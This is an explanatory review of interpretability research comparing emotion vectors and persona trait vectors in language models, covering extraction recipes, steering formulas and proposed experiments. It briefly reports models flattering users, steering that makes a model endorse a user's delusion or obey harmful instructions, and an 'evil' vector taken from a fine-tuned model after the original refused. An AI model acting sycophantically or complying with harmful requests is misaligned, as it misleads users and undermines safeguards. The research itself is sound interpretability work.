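# Whether emotion directions and persona trait directions are separate inside language models

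## Emotional states, character traits and directions in a model

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Researchers have found patterns in those numbers that correspond to emotions, such as desperation, calm or love, and to character traits, such as malice or sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear). Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of pattern in separate papers, using different methods, and it is still unclear whether they are different things inside the model or overlapping descriptions of one thing.

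Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined flattery in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. In one test, a user said that their late grandfather communicated with them by flickering the lights and controlling the television. The model replied that the user was finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, and only then gently mentioned that human brains are good at finding patterns. A pattern of activity in the model that the researchers had labeled "loving" was strong during the supportive opening and weaker during the correction.

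A warm, flattering reply could have three explanations. The model may have been in a warm state that passed as the reply went on. It may have a standing disposition to agree with people, and the warmth came along with it. Or "loving" and "sycophantic" may be two names for much the same internal pattern, which one team found using stories about love and another using flattering replies. A developer who wants less flattery would respond differently to each. They could watch for a passing state and damp it when it appears, while a standing disposition probably calls for different training. If there is only one pattern, they can't remove the flattery without also removing the warmth.

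### Tokens, layers and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "truthfulness" might become "truth", "ful" and "ness". For each token the model computes a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (80 in Meta's Llama 3 70B). Each layer adds its result to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". Some layers combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation of the athlete and add the fact that he plays basketball. Other layers carry that fact to the last token, where the model predicts "basketball".

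The activation space is the set of all vectors that the residual stream could hold. Researchers treat a direction in that space as representing a concept when the model's activations lie further along it in text that involves the concept than in other text. An emotion vector is a direction computed from text in which someone has a given emotion. A persona vector is a direction computed by contrasting responses that show a character trait with responses that show its opposite.

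To read a direction off the model's activity, one computes a projection. For an activity vector *h* and a direction *v*,

projection of *h* on *v* = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

where *h* · *v* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the projection is 3. Geometrically, it is the point one reaches by dropping a perpendicular from *h* onto the line of *v*. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages that differed only in how much Tylenol a user had just taken, 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. In the model's later layers the projection on "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose, although the user in both messages reported feeling great.

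Cosine similarity compares two directions with each other and ignores their lengths:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Among the emotion vectors in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), happy and joyful have a similarity of 0.97, while optimistic and upset have a similarity of −0.83.

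Steering changes the activity instead of reading it. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream and looks at what happens to the output. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write the operation as

*h* ← *h* + *c* μ *v* / ‖*v*‖

where μ is the average length of the model's activity vectors at that layer and *c* is the strength, so that *c* = 0.1 adds a push one tenth as long as a typical vector. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with "loving" at that strength when a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With steering, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to go on. Steering by the same amount in the opposite direction produced a blunter rejection than the model's usual one.

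The two formulas together have a consequence that matters for everything that follows. Steering along *v* also shifts the projection on any other direction *u*, by *c* μ cos(*u*, *v*). If the cosine similarity is 0.3, a push of 10 units along one direction moves the activity 3 units along the other, with no psychological connection needed. An experimenter can remove this overlap by subtracting from *u* its component along *v*:

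*r* = *u* − ((*u* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

The remainder direction *r* is at right angles to *v*. Steering along *r* therefore leaves the projection on *v* unchanged at that layer, though later layers may still connect the two directions.

### States and traits in people and in models

In psychology, a state is a condition that comes and goes with the situation, and a trait is a disposition that holds across situations. A person can be anxious before an exam without being an anxious person. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, summarize latent state-trait theory, which splits behavior into a trait, a state and error. They write this as *Y* = τ + *s*(*X*) + ε, where behavior *Y* is the sum of a stable level τ, a response *s* to the situation *X*, and noise ε. Separating these terms requires observing someone in many situations, because the stable level only shows up as what remains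 when the situations vary. In personality research, most of the variation in trait-related behavior occurs within the same person from one moment to the next, so the stable level is less dominant than everyday talk about character suggests. Some theories define traits entirely in terms of states.

The way a model works gives little support for the natural assumption that emotion vectors are its states and persona vectors are its traits.

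A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence because their brain activity carries on, whereas a language model computes a new vector for every token. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors they studied follow the *operative emotion*, the emotion concept most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, which need not be the assistant's own emotion. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, the vectors track a character's emotions while Claude writes a story about that character, and may return to tracking Claude's when the story ends.

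This makes emotion vectors look even more fleeting than human states, but their effects can last through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For every token, the model stores a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information. At a later token, the model computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds information from the values with the best-matching keys to that token's residual stream. Something computed at token 20 can therefore affect token 400 without being visible at the tokens in between.

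Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B a prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, reaching back to 100 earlier tokens). They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began, and attention carried it forward until the word was due. They use the example against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that successive steps of a model share little beyond the written transcript. They disagree with him about whether a lasting mind could exist in such a system, but the mechanism also matters for detecting emotions. An emotion might persist in the stored keys and values without leaving a trace in the residual stream, which is the only place emotion vectors are measured. Sofroniew and colleagues leave this possibility open.

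A persona vector measures activity at particular tokens, as an emotion vector does, so its signal can change during a conversation even though it is named after a trait. It does not measure the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which are the obvious place for a lasting disposition because they stay fixed throughout a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that models drift away from their usual assistant persona within a single conversation, often when the user is emotionally vulnerable. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) found that internal features related to personality can peak on particular words or at the ends of clauses.

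### Two lines of research with a common origin

Both kinds of direction come from the same set of methods. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying a model through patterns across its whole activity instead of through single artificial neurons. With the help of GPT-4, they wrote over 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to provoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming it, and extracted a direction for each emotion from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They also extracted directions for honesty, immorality and power-seeking. They read every direction by taking its dot product with the model's activity, and one way they controlled the model was by adding the direction to that activity. Adding the happiness direction took the model from obeying none of a set of harmful instructions to obeying all of them, while adding the sadness direction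 left it at none.

Zou and colleagues classed emotion as a "concept", something the model knows about, and lying and power-seeking as "functions", things the model does. They recommended different prompts for each. Later researchers have partly kept this division, deriving emotion vectors from text about emotional characters and persona vectors from the model's own behavior.

Research on trait directions took its current form in 2025, when Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues extracted seven vectors from two small open models: evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor as additional cases. In January 2026 Lu and colleagues extended the approach to 275 roles and 240 traits. Researchers have not fully settled what these vectors represent. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that researchers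 use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and adopt a working definition of persona as a behavioral disposition of a language model. In April 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues followed with a large study of emotions, which included vectors for 171 emotion words.

Studies of emotions and studies of traits use some of the same words. Sofroniew and colleagues treat "calm", "bitter" and "patient" as emotions, while Lu and colleagues treat them as traits. *PERSONA* (2026) also treats calm as a trait. Its calm vector has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with its vector for dependable, which suggests that it represents composure as a part of someone's character more than a temporary feeling. Whether the calm vector in the emotion studies points the same way has to be tested, since the shared label is not evidence either way.

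### Four meanings of "separable"

Saying that emotions and traits are separate inside a model could mean at least four things. Each has its own test. (Fine-tuning, in the third row, is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.)

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different directions | Emotion vectors, even in combination, account for hardly more of a persona vector than random directions would | A persona vector lies close to one emotion vector, or a mixture of several reproduces most of it |
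| Different duration | On the same text, persona projections hold steady while emotion projections rise and fall | Both kinds of projection change at the same pace |
| Different response to fine-tuning | Training that strengthens a trait raises its persona projection and leaves emotion projections where they were, or the reverse | The two shift together across many different training sets |
| Independent causal effect | Steering an emotion leaves the trait's behavior alone, and steering the trait leaves emotional expression alone | Steering one changes the other, even after the experimenter has removed the overlap between the directions |

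Comparing vectors only in pairs can easily give the wrong result on the first test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.016, so 0.2 is far from chance even though it looks small. Small similarities can also add up. If 25 emotion vectors were at right angles to one another and each had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a persona vector, a weighted sum of them would equal the persona vector exactly, because 25 × 0.2² = 1.

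Comparing how long emotion and persona signals last requires measuring both over the same unit of text. Sofroniew and colleagues show emotion activity token by token, whereas Lu and colleagues average the activity within each turn when they chart a persona's drift over a conversation. Averaging smooths any signal, so a persona might seem steadier than an emotion only because its activity was averaged.

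Fine-tuning can change the direction that represents a concept, or it can leave the direction alone and change how strongly the model's activity lies along it. Researchers need to distinguish these effects. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the training that turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant. This method can detect changes in strength, but it does not measure whether the directions changed.

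Predicting a concept well is not enough to show that a direction has a causal role in a model. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence: the direction correlates with the concept, adding or subtracting it changes the output, removing it impairs performance, and restoring it after removal recovers performance. They compared methods of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is, and steering with the direction from the most predictive method had almost no effect on the model's output.

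None of the four claims implies the others. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because a later layer may read activity along one and write to the other. Two separate patterns may shift together in fine-tuning because flattering replies in the training data also tend to be warm. Signals along two partly overlapping directions can also change differently over a conversation, since even at a cosine similarity of 0.5, the part of one unit-length direction that is perpendicular to the other has a length of 0.87.

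Causal dependence may also be mostly one-way. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat along directions for sycophancy and warmth. Steering against sycophancy cut the model's warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5, while steering toward warmth barely changed its sycophancy score, from 85.0 to 84.5. Sycophancy was already close to its ceiling, so the second result is weak evidence of independence. The experiment also treated warmth as a trait, not an emotion. It is still one of the closest things to a direct comparison, because no study appears to have measured full sets of emotion and persona vectors in one model on all four counts.

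## How emotion vectors and persona vectors are computed

Researchers compute both emotion vectors and persona vectors by averaging a model's activity over text that shows a concept, then subtracting its average activity over some other text. The standard methods for the two use different kinds of text and subtract different averages, so an emotion vector and a persona vector could point in different directions even if the model represented emotions and traits in the same way.

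### The emotion recipe

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words and 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every combination of emotion and topic, which produced 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, because a vector built from text full of the word "desperate" might detect only the word. The model instead had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances, in either the first or third person. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent check has bounced refreshes his bank balance every hour and carries his headphones to a pawn shop.

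The researchers recorded the residual stream while the model processed each story, and averaged it over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over all the stories for an emotion *e* gives a vector *m*ₑ. From this they subtracted the mean over all the emotions:

*u*ₑ = *m*ₑ − (1/171) Σ *m*ᵢ, where *i* runs over the 171 emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Some material unrelated to emotion can still remain. To find it, the researchers generated deliberately flat dialogues between a person and an AI assistant about code, facts and practical tasks, with no pleasantries. They then computed the principal components of the model's activity on these dialogues. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much of the variation in the data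 each one accounts for. The researchers took the top components *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, enough to explain 50% of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector:

*v*ₑ = *u*ₑ − Σ (*u*ₑ · *p*ⱼ) *p*ⱼ, where *j* runs from 1 to *k*

The result, *v*ₑ, is the emotion vector. Sofroniew and colleagues report that this last step smoothed out some token-to-token fluctuation, and that their main findings also hold without it. Most of their analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

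The model's average activity differs between any two sets of text, so the method would produce a vector even if the model had no concept of the emotion. The researchers therefore tested the vectors on text unlike the stories. They wrote twelve user messages that each imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, someone is breaking in while the user's phone is almost dead. They measured activity just before the model's reply, and the vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages. This fits a model that tends to answer with sympathy, but it also means that a high "loving" reading is weak evidence about any particular message.

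In the Tylenol comparison and several other tests, the researchers changed only a number in a user's message. A vector that detected only emotional vocabulary could not have distinguished a safe dose from a dangerous one, because the wording stayed the same.

Steering gave evidence that the emotion vectors causally affect the model's output. Adding an emotion vector while the model completed the sentence "He feels" made the matching emotion word more likely and other emotion words less likely. When a user asked "What just happened?", the steered model answered, as it normally would, that it had no context for the question. It did not mention details from the stories, such as pawn shops or bounced checks, which suggests that the vectors carry little of the stories' plots. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the model's preference for that activity by 212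 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303 points.

These tests show that the vectors track emotional content and influence what the model writes, but not that they represent passing states. In one of the stories for "calm", a cook hears that the head chef has retired, keeps chopping vegetables with steady strokes, and stays late to teach the new cooks in a patient voice. A reader can't tell from the story whether the cook is only calm that evening or is a calm person.

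The choice of stories also affects the vectors. Anthropic released neither its code nor its stories, so other teams have had to rebuild the method from its description. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) did a full-size reconstruction, using 205,200 new stories, again from Claude Sonnet 4.5, to extract vectors from Google's Gemma 2 models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used only nine stories per emotion, but they had two sets of them, one written by the open model Apertus-8B and one by Gemma-4-E4B, and ran both sets through both models. The second main axis of the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of how intense each emotion is at up to 0.45 with Gemma's stories, but never above 0.21 with Apertus's, even inside Gemma. The same model can therefore appear to represent intensity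 well or badly depending on which model wrote the stories.

### The persona recipe

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes Chen and colleagues' original method for computing persona vectors. For each trait, a strong language model first writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model sees before the conversation begins. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite. The same language model also writes a scoring guide and forty questions, half for computing the vector and half for testing it. The model under study then answers each question ten times under each prompt. With 20 questions and five pairs of prompts, this produces 1,000 answers under the prompts that ask for the trait and 1,000 under those that ask for its opposite.

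A second language model acts as judge and discards answers that do not fit their prompt. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran, the judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and they kept only answers that passed a threshold of 50 on both. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over all the answers on each side, and subtracted:

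*v* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻

Here *h*⁺ is the average for answers that show the trait and *h*⁻ is the average for answers that show its opposite. One question for "evil" is about a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. A model prompted to be evil might advise keeping the money and returning the empty wallet. With the opposite prompt, it would advise returning everything.

*Persona Matters* (2026) lists three options for which tokens to average over: all the tokens of the prompt, only its last token, or all the tokens of the answer. Chen and colleagues compared averaging over the answer with the prompt-based options and chose the answer, and most later studies have done the same.

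Lu and colleagues scaled up the method by writing 240 questions and using them for every role. With five system prompts per role, this gave 1,200 answers each. They computed their trait vectors the same way. Before looking for the main axes of variation among the role vectors, they subtracted the mean over all roles, much as Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over all emotions.

The persona method works only if the model will produce responses that show the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Whenever "evil" appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to give evil answers, so there were no evil responses to average. The researchers instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and transferred it to the original, where it produced evil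 behavior. A missing persona vector can therefore result from a refusal, even when the model has a usable direction for the trait.

The opposite problem arises with traits that a model shows by default. Zeng and colleagues found that both models were empathetic without steering when they answered as clinicians. The instruction to show such a trait probably changes little, and most of the difference comes from the instruction to suppress it.

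### How the recipes can create or hide a gap

| | Emotion recipe | Persona recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Short stories about characters | The model's own answers to questions |
| Instruction in view | None | A system prompt asking for the trait or its opposite |
| What the researchers subtract | The mean over all 171 emotions | The mean over answers showing the opposite trait |
| Check on the text | Researchers read a sample of 300 stories | A judge model scores every answer |
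| Further cleaning | Removal of components found in neutral dialogues | None |
| Amount of text | 1,200 stories per emotion | From 100 to 1,200 answers per side, before filtering |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how much the kind of text matters by extracting three "evil" vectors from OLMo-3-7B as it continued descriptions of a character called Alex, lines of dialogue, and short narratives. The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, although steering with each of them made the model's text more evil in nearly every format. A similarity of 0.4 between an emotion vector from stories and a persona vector from answers would be weak evidence that they represent different kinds of thing, because two vectors for the same trait can be just as far apart.

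Some of that distance may be noise, since only 14% of the dialogue pairs and 28% of the narrative pairs passed the judge's filter. But the vectors changed little when the researchers repeated the extraction with another judge. Each had a similarity of at least 0.93 with its earlier version.

Emotion vectors seem to depend less on the kind of text they are computed from, as long as they represent the same person's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues recomputed theirs from dialogues in which both speakers had assigned emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion resembled the ones from stories. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal to the current speaker's, although both sets came from the same tokens. Persona vectors always represent the speaker's traits, so a fair comparison should use emotion vectors that represent the speaker's emotion.

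The vectors may also depend on whether the model writes the text or only reads it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes both methods. One uses activations from the midpoint of stories as the model writes them, and the other uses activations from the last token of passages written in advance. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the two methods can disagree. It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from writing as opposed to reading, because the first method uses ten stories per emotion, the second uses three passages, and the token positions differ.

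Subtracting the mean over 171 emotions removes anything that all emotional text shares. If the model had a direction for emotional language in general, the subtraction would delete it from every emotion vector. A persona vector for "dramatic" could lie mostly along that direction and still show no similarity to any single emotion vector, because of how the emotion vectors were computed.

A two-way contrast can instead make separate directions look related. Flattering answers tend to be warmer than honest ones, so subtracting one from the other leaves some warmth in the sycophancy vector. Suppose sycophancy has a direction *s* and warmth a direction *w*, both of length 1 and at right angles, and that the flattering answers differ from the honest ones by *s* + 0.5*w*. The sycophancy vector's cosine similarity with warmth is then 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, although the similarity between *s*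 and *w* is 0.

The direction also depends on which opposite is chosen. "Honest" contrasted with "deceptive" can give a different direction from "honest" contrasted with "tactful", so *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept and its opposite as a single unit.

While a model writes an evil answer, the instruction to be evil is still in its context, and the model can attend to it at every token. The persona vector may therefore partly represent the instruction as well as the evil content of the answer. Since the instruction never changes, this part of the vector could also make a persona signal look steadier than an emotion signal.

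Scherbakov and colleagues ran the same stories through a model in five formats, two of which placed a note before the story naming both the concept and its opposite. The resulting vectors had average similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This suggests that added text matters little when it is the same for both sides of a pair, because its effect cancels in the subtraction. In the persona recipe, the two sides have different instructions, so their effects don't cancel. A simple control would be to generate the answers as usual, delete the system prompt, run the answers through the model again, and recompute the vector. If the vector barely changed, the presence of the instructions during the original measurement would not be the issue.

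Sofroniew and colleagues removed the main components of neutral assistant dialogues from their emotion vectors, while the persona recipe has no such step. This difference limits how similar the two kinds of vector can be. Every emotion vector is at right angles to the removed components, so it can only match the part of a persona vector that lies outside them. If a fraction *f* of a persona vector's squared length lies along those components, its cosine similarity with any emotion vector is at most √(1 − *f*), or 0.71 when *f* is one half.

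This could be a problem because the neutral dialogues consist of an assistant answering questions, and Lu and colleagues found that the main axis among their trait vectors runs from assistant-like traits to their opposites. The removed components might overlap with that axis, though nobody appears to have measured the overlap. Sofroniew and colleagues' findings hold without the cleaning, but they did not compare emotion vectors with persona vectors, so the cleaning could still affect such a comparison.

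A vector can be good at detecting a concept while its direction is still unreliable. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted the same vector twice from separate sets of stories. With eight stories on each side, the vectors could already tell new stories apart fairly well, but two versions of the same vector had a similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity was 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories and above 0.99 with 500.

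Noise of this kind makes vectors look less alike than they are. If two versions of vector *a* agree at *r*ₐ and two versions of vector *b* agree at *r*ᵦ, and the noise in each is independent, then

measured similarity ≈ true similarity × √(*r*ₐ *r*ᵦ)

If each of two vectors agrees with a second version of itself at 0.43, a true similarity of 0.8 between the two would be measured as about 0.34. Studies that compare directions need to report this agreement for each vector, but few do.

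Emotion and persona vectors from different layers are not comparable, even within one model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found that the average similarity between a 24-layer model's emotion vectors was 0.96 at layer 6, 0.36 at layer 12 and 0.93 at layer 24. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer of their models, while Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used one about two-thirds of the way through.

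### Each recipe works for both kinds of concept

The persona-vector method can be applied to emotions as well as traits. One open-source project ran the published persona-vector code on Qwen3-14B to compute vectors for joy, love, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger. The only change was to replace the trait with an emotion. The project used five positive and five negative system prompts with 20 questions, giving 100 answers on each side, and averaged over the answers as usual. The seven vectors were similar, so the developers subtracted from each one everything it shared with the other six. They then colored each token of the model's output according to the emotion whose vector was most active.

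The project tested its vectors less thoroughly than Sofroniew and colleagues tested theirs, so it is poor evidence about what Qwen3-14B represents. It does show that nothing in the method itself distinguishes states from traits. The output is called an emotion vector only because the prompt named an emotion, such as "joy".

Emotions and traits also overlap in Zeng and colleagues' list of general traits, which includes "angry", "somber" and "optimistic" alongside "sycophantic" and "evil". They extracted vectors for all of these in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues treat "angry" and "optimistic" as emotions.

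The story recipe is just as flexible. Scherbakov and colleagues used it for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, with 1,000 stories for each concept. A language model invented setups and wrote two stories from each, one for each concept in the pair. The pairs include the poles of the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, such as extraversion and neuroticism. These vectors can change what a model writes. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B toward "helplessness" and asked for a post about whether people can improve their circumstances, it wrote that those born into poverty rarely escape. When they steered it toward "hardiness", it wrote that determination and hard work let anyone break free.

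### A two-by-two design

Both methods work for both kinds of concept, so researchers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the concept by computing four sets of vectors in one model: emotions from stories, emotions from instructions, traits from stories and traits from instructions. They would use the same layer, amount of text, cleaning and type of contrast for all four.

Existing work covers each of the four combinations, but no study appears to have covered all of them in one model with comparable concepts. The model closest to full coverage is Qwen3-8B, in which Scherbakov and colleagues extracted traits from stories, and Zeng and colleagues extracted both traits and emotion-like concepts from instructions.

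The hard part is choosing matched concepts, so that the same word appears once as a state and once as a trait. Comparing "sad" with "sycophantic" would show little, because the words differ in meaning and their vectors should differ whether or not the model separates states from traits. For "anxious", the state stories could be about a normally relaxed person before a job interview, and the trait stories about a habitual worrier. Some of the trait stories would have to show that person on a day when nothing is wrong. Otherwise both sets would describe the same momentary anxiety, and the vectors would match for that reason alone. The instructions would need the same care, with "you are nervous about this conversation" for the state and "you are a nervous person" for the trait.

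The two comparisons that matter are between the state and trait versions of a word when both come from the same recipe, and between the story and instruction versions when both describe a state or both describe a trait. "High" and "low" in the table below are relative to the highest similarity possible given the noise, √(*r*ₐ *r*ᵦ).

| State and trait versions, same recipe | Story and instruction versions, same kind | What it would mean |
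|---|---|---|
| Low similarity | High similarity | The model represents passing and lasting conditions along different directions |
| High similarity | Low similarity | Differences between published emotion and persona vectors may come largely from the recipes |
| High similarity | High similarity | The model uses much the same direction for a state and the matching trait |
| Low similarity | Low similarity | Both the concept and the recipe affect the direction, and neither recipe gives a clean measure |

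The two methods could also give different results, with state and trait versions differing when they come from instructions but not when they come from stories. That would suggest that the model distinguishes a mood from a character when it has to act one out, but not when it reads about one. Or the difference might arise only because the trait instruction is still in the context, which the control of deleting the system prompt could check. If the versions differed only when they came from stories, the likely explanation would be that a story has room to show how a character usually behaves, while a single answer does not.

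The experiment would be cheap for this field. Scherbakov and colleagues spent about $0.48 per pair of concepts to generate 2,000 stories, and released their prompts. Generating and judging the answers for the instruction recipe would cost more, but a few dozen matched words would be enough to tell which row of the table describes a model.

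## How far the two sets of directions overlap

The 171 emotion words used by Sofroniew and colleagues include "hostile", "kind", "patient", "greedy", "stubborn" and "docile", which can also describe character. The trait lists of Lu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues also include words for emotions, such as "calm" and "angry", so the labels alone create some overlap. An average similarity between "emotions" and "traits" would therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of words. A fair comparison would report ambiguous words like "calm" separately from words that are clearly emotions, like "terrified", or clearly traits, like "sycophantic".

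Some of these ambiguous words are prominent among the emotion vectors. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the extraction on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. "Kind" was at the positive extreme of the main axis, along with "optimistic" and "cheerful". The vector for "compassionate" had a cosine similarity of 0.965 with "empathetic" and 0.930 with "kind".

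Without a direct comparison of emotion and persona trait directions, the evidence comes from separate maps of each set and from measurements of overlap between other kinds of directions.

### The main axes of emotion space

Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of their 171 emotion vectors. The first accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene, reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. (Hollowell points out that some figures in the same paper give 27% and 14%.) Psychologists call these two dimensions valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how activated or intense it is. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position on the first component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81, and position on the second with rated arousal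 at 0.66.

Other models show much the same valence axis. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 across six Gemma 2 models. Van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations of 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B, which is from a different family.

Arousal is less stable. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 almost matches the original, but it appears only in later layers and only when the analysis covers all 171 emotions. When Hollowell recomputed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal moved off the second axis. This is probably because the second and third components explain similar shares of the variance (13.4% and 11.6%), so a small change in the data can mix them. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. Across the six Gemma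 2 models, the arousal correlation varied from 0.36 to 0.67.

In models that process images as well as text, emotion vectors also correlate strongly with valence more often than with arousal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares 21 sets of emotion vectors with human ratings. The correlation exceeded 0.8 for valence in 14 sets and for arousal in only four.

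Part of the valence axis exists before a model has processed any context. Every token has a fixed starting vector, which the model looks up in a table before the first layer. In the six Gemma 2 models, emotion vectors built from those tables alone correlated at 0.48 to 0.51 with human valence ratings, but at only 0.12 to 0.18 with arousal ratings. Hostile answers contain more unpleasant words than friendly ones, so a persona vector for hostility could resemble negative emotion vectors partly because of vocabulary.

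### The main axes of trait space

Just four components account for 70% of the variance among Lu and colleagues' 240 trait vectors in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven components account for the same share in Llama 3.3 70B. In Gemma and Qwen, the first component runs from calm, methodical and conscientious to edgy and mercurial. In Llama, it runs from diplomatic and supportive to flippant, petty and bitter.

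Judging by their labels, the calm-to-mercurial axis resembles arousal and the supportive-to-bitter axis resembles valence. Nobody appears to have measured the angles between these axes and those in emotion space.

Lu and colleagues also looked at 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard. To get a direction they call the Assistant Axis, they took the model's average activity when it answered as its normal assistant self and subtracted the average over the roles it fully played. This axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component of the role vectors at the middle layer of all three models, so roles differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant. In Qwen, the traits closest to the assistant end include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the opposite end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. Some of these words suggest an emotional tone,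 but "transparent" and "enigmatic" have more to do with how someone communicates. The Assistant Axis is therefore unlikely to be the same thing as an emotion axis, although it could overlap with one.

The clearest sign of overlap comes from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026). The study adapted the persona method to 385 scales, each with two opposite ends, by having Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct respond to scenarios as characters known for one end or the other. The first principal component explains 37% of the variance and separates knowledgeable, precise characters from ignorant, vague ones. The second explains 22% and combines warmth with pleasantness. It includes both trait scales, such as cruel–kind and forgiving–vengeful, and emotion scales, such as joyful–miserable and grumpy–cheery.

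Moods and character traits therefore share a major axis in this model, at least when the same method produces both. But Geng and colleagues extracted "joyful" as a trait a character is known for, so their result does not show that passing joy lies on that axis. The larger axis, competence, has no obvious counterpart among the emotions. If the two spaces shared only the warmth and pleasantness axis, emotion vectors would account for roughly a fifth of the variation in these traits.

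Trait directions also overlap with each other. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for calm and careless have a similarity of −0.71, and those for outgoing and careless have a similarity of 0.64, although the paper describes its ten vectors for the two ends of each Big Five trait as approximately orthogonal. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, compressed their Big Five directions into a smaller shared space that kept over 95% of what they call the inter-trait energy. This is a modest reduction, since they started with only five directions.

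Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found much less overlap between the same five traits. They gave Llama 3.3 70B descriptions of 406 fictional characters and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each character's score on a trait. The method probably explains some of the disagreement, because a difference of averages includes everything that tends to accompany a trait, while a regression can give little weight to features that also vary for other reasons. Comparing emotion vectors from one method with trait vectors from the other would therefore mix the effect of the method with any difference between emotions and traits.

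### Measuring the overlap

For two vectors of length 1, the square of their cosine similarity *c* is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. After subtraction, the remainder has length

‖*r*‖ = √(1 − *c*²)

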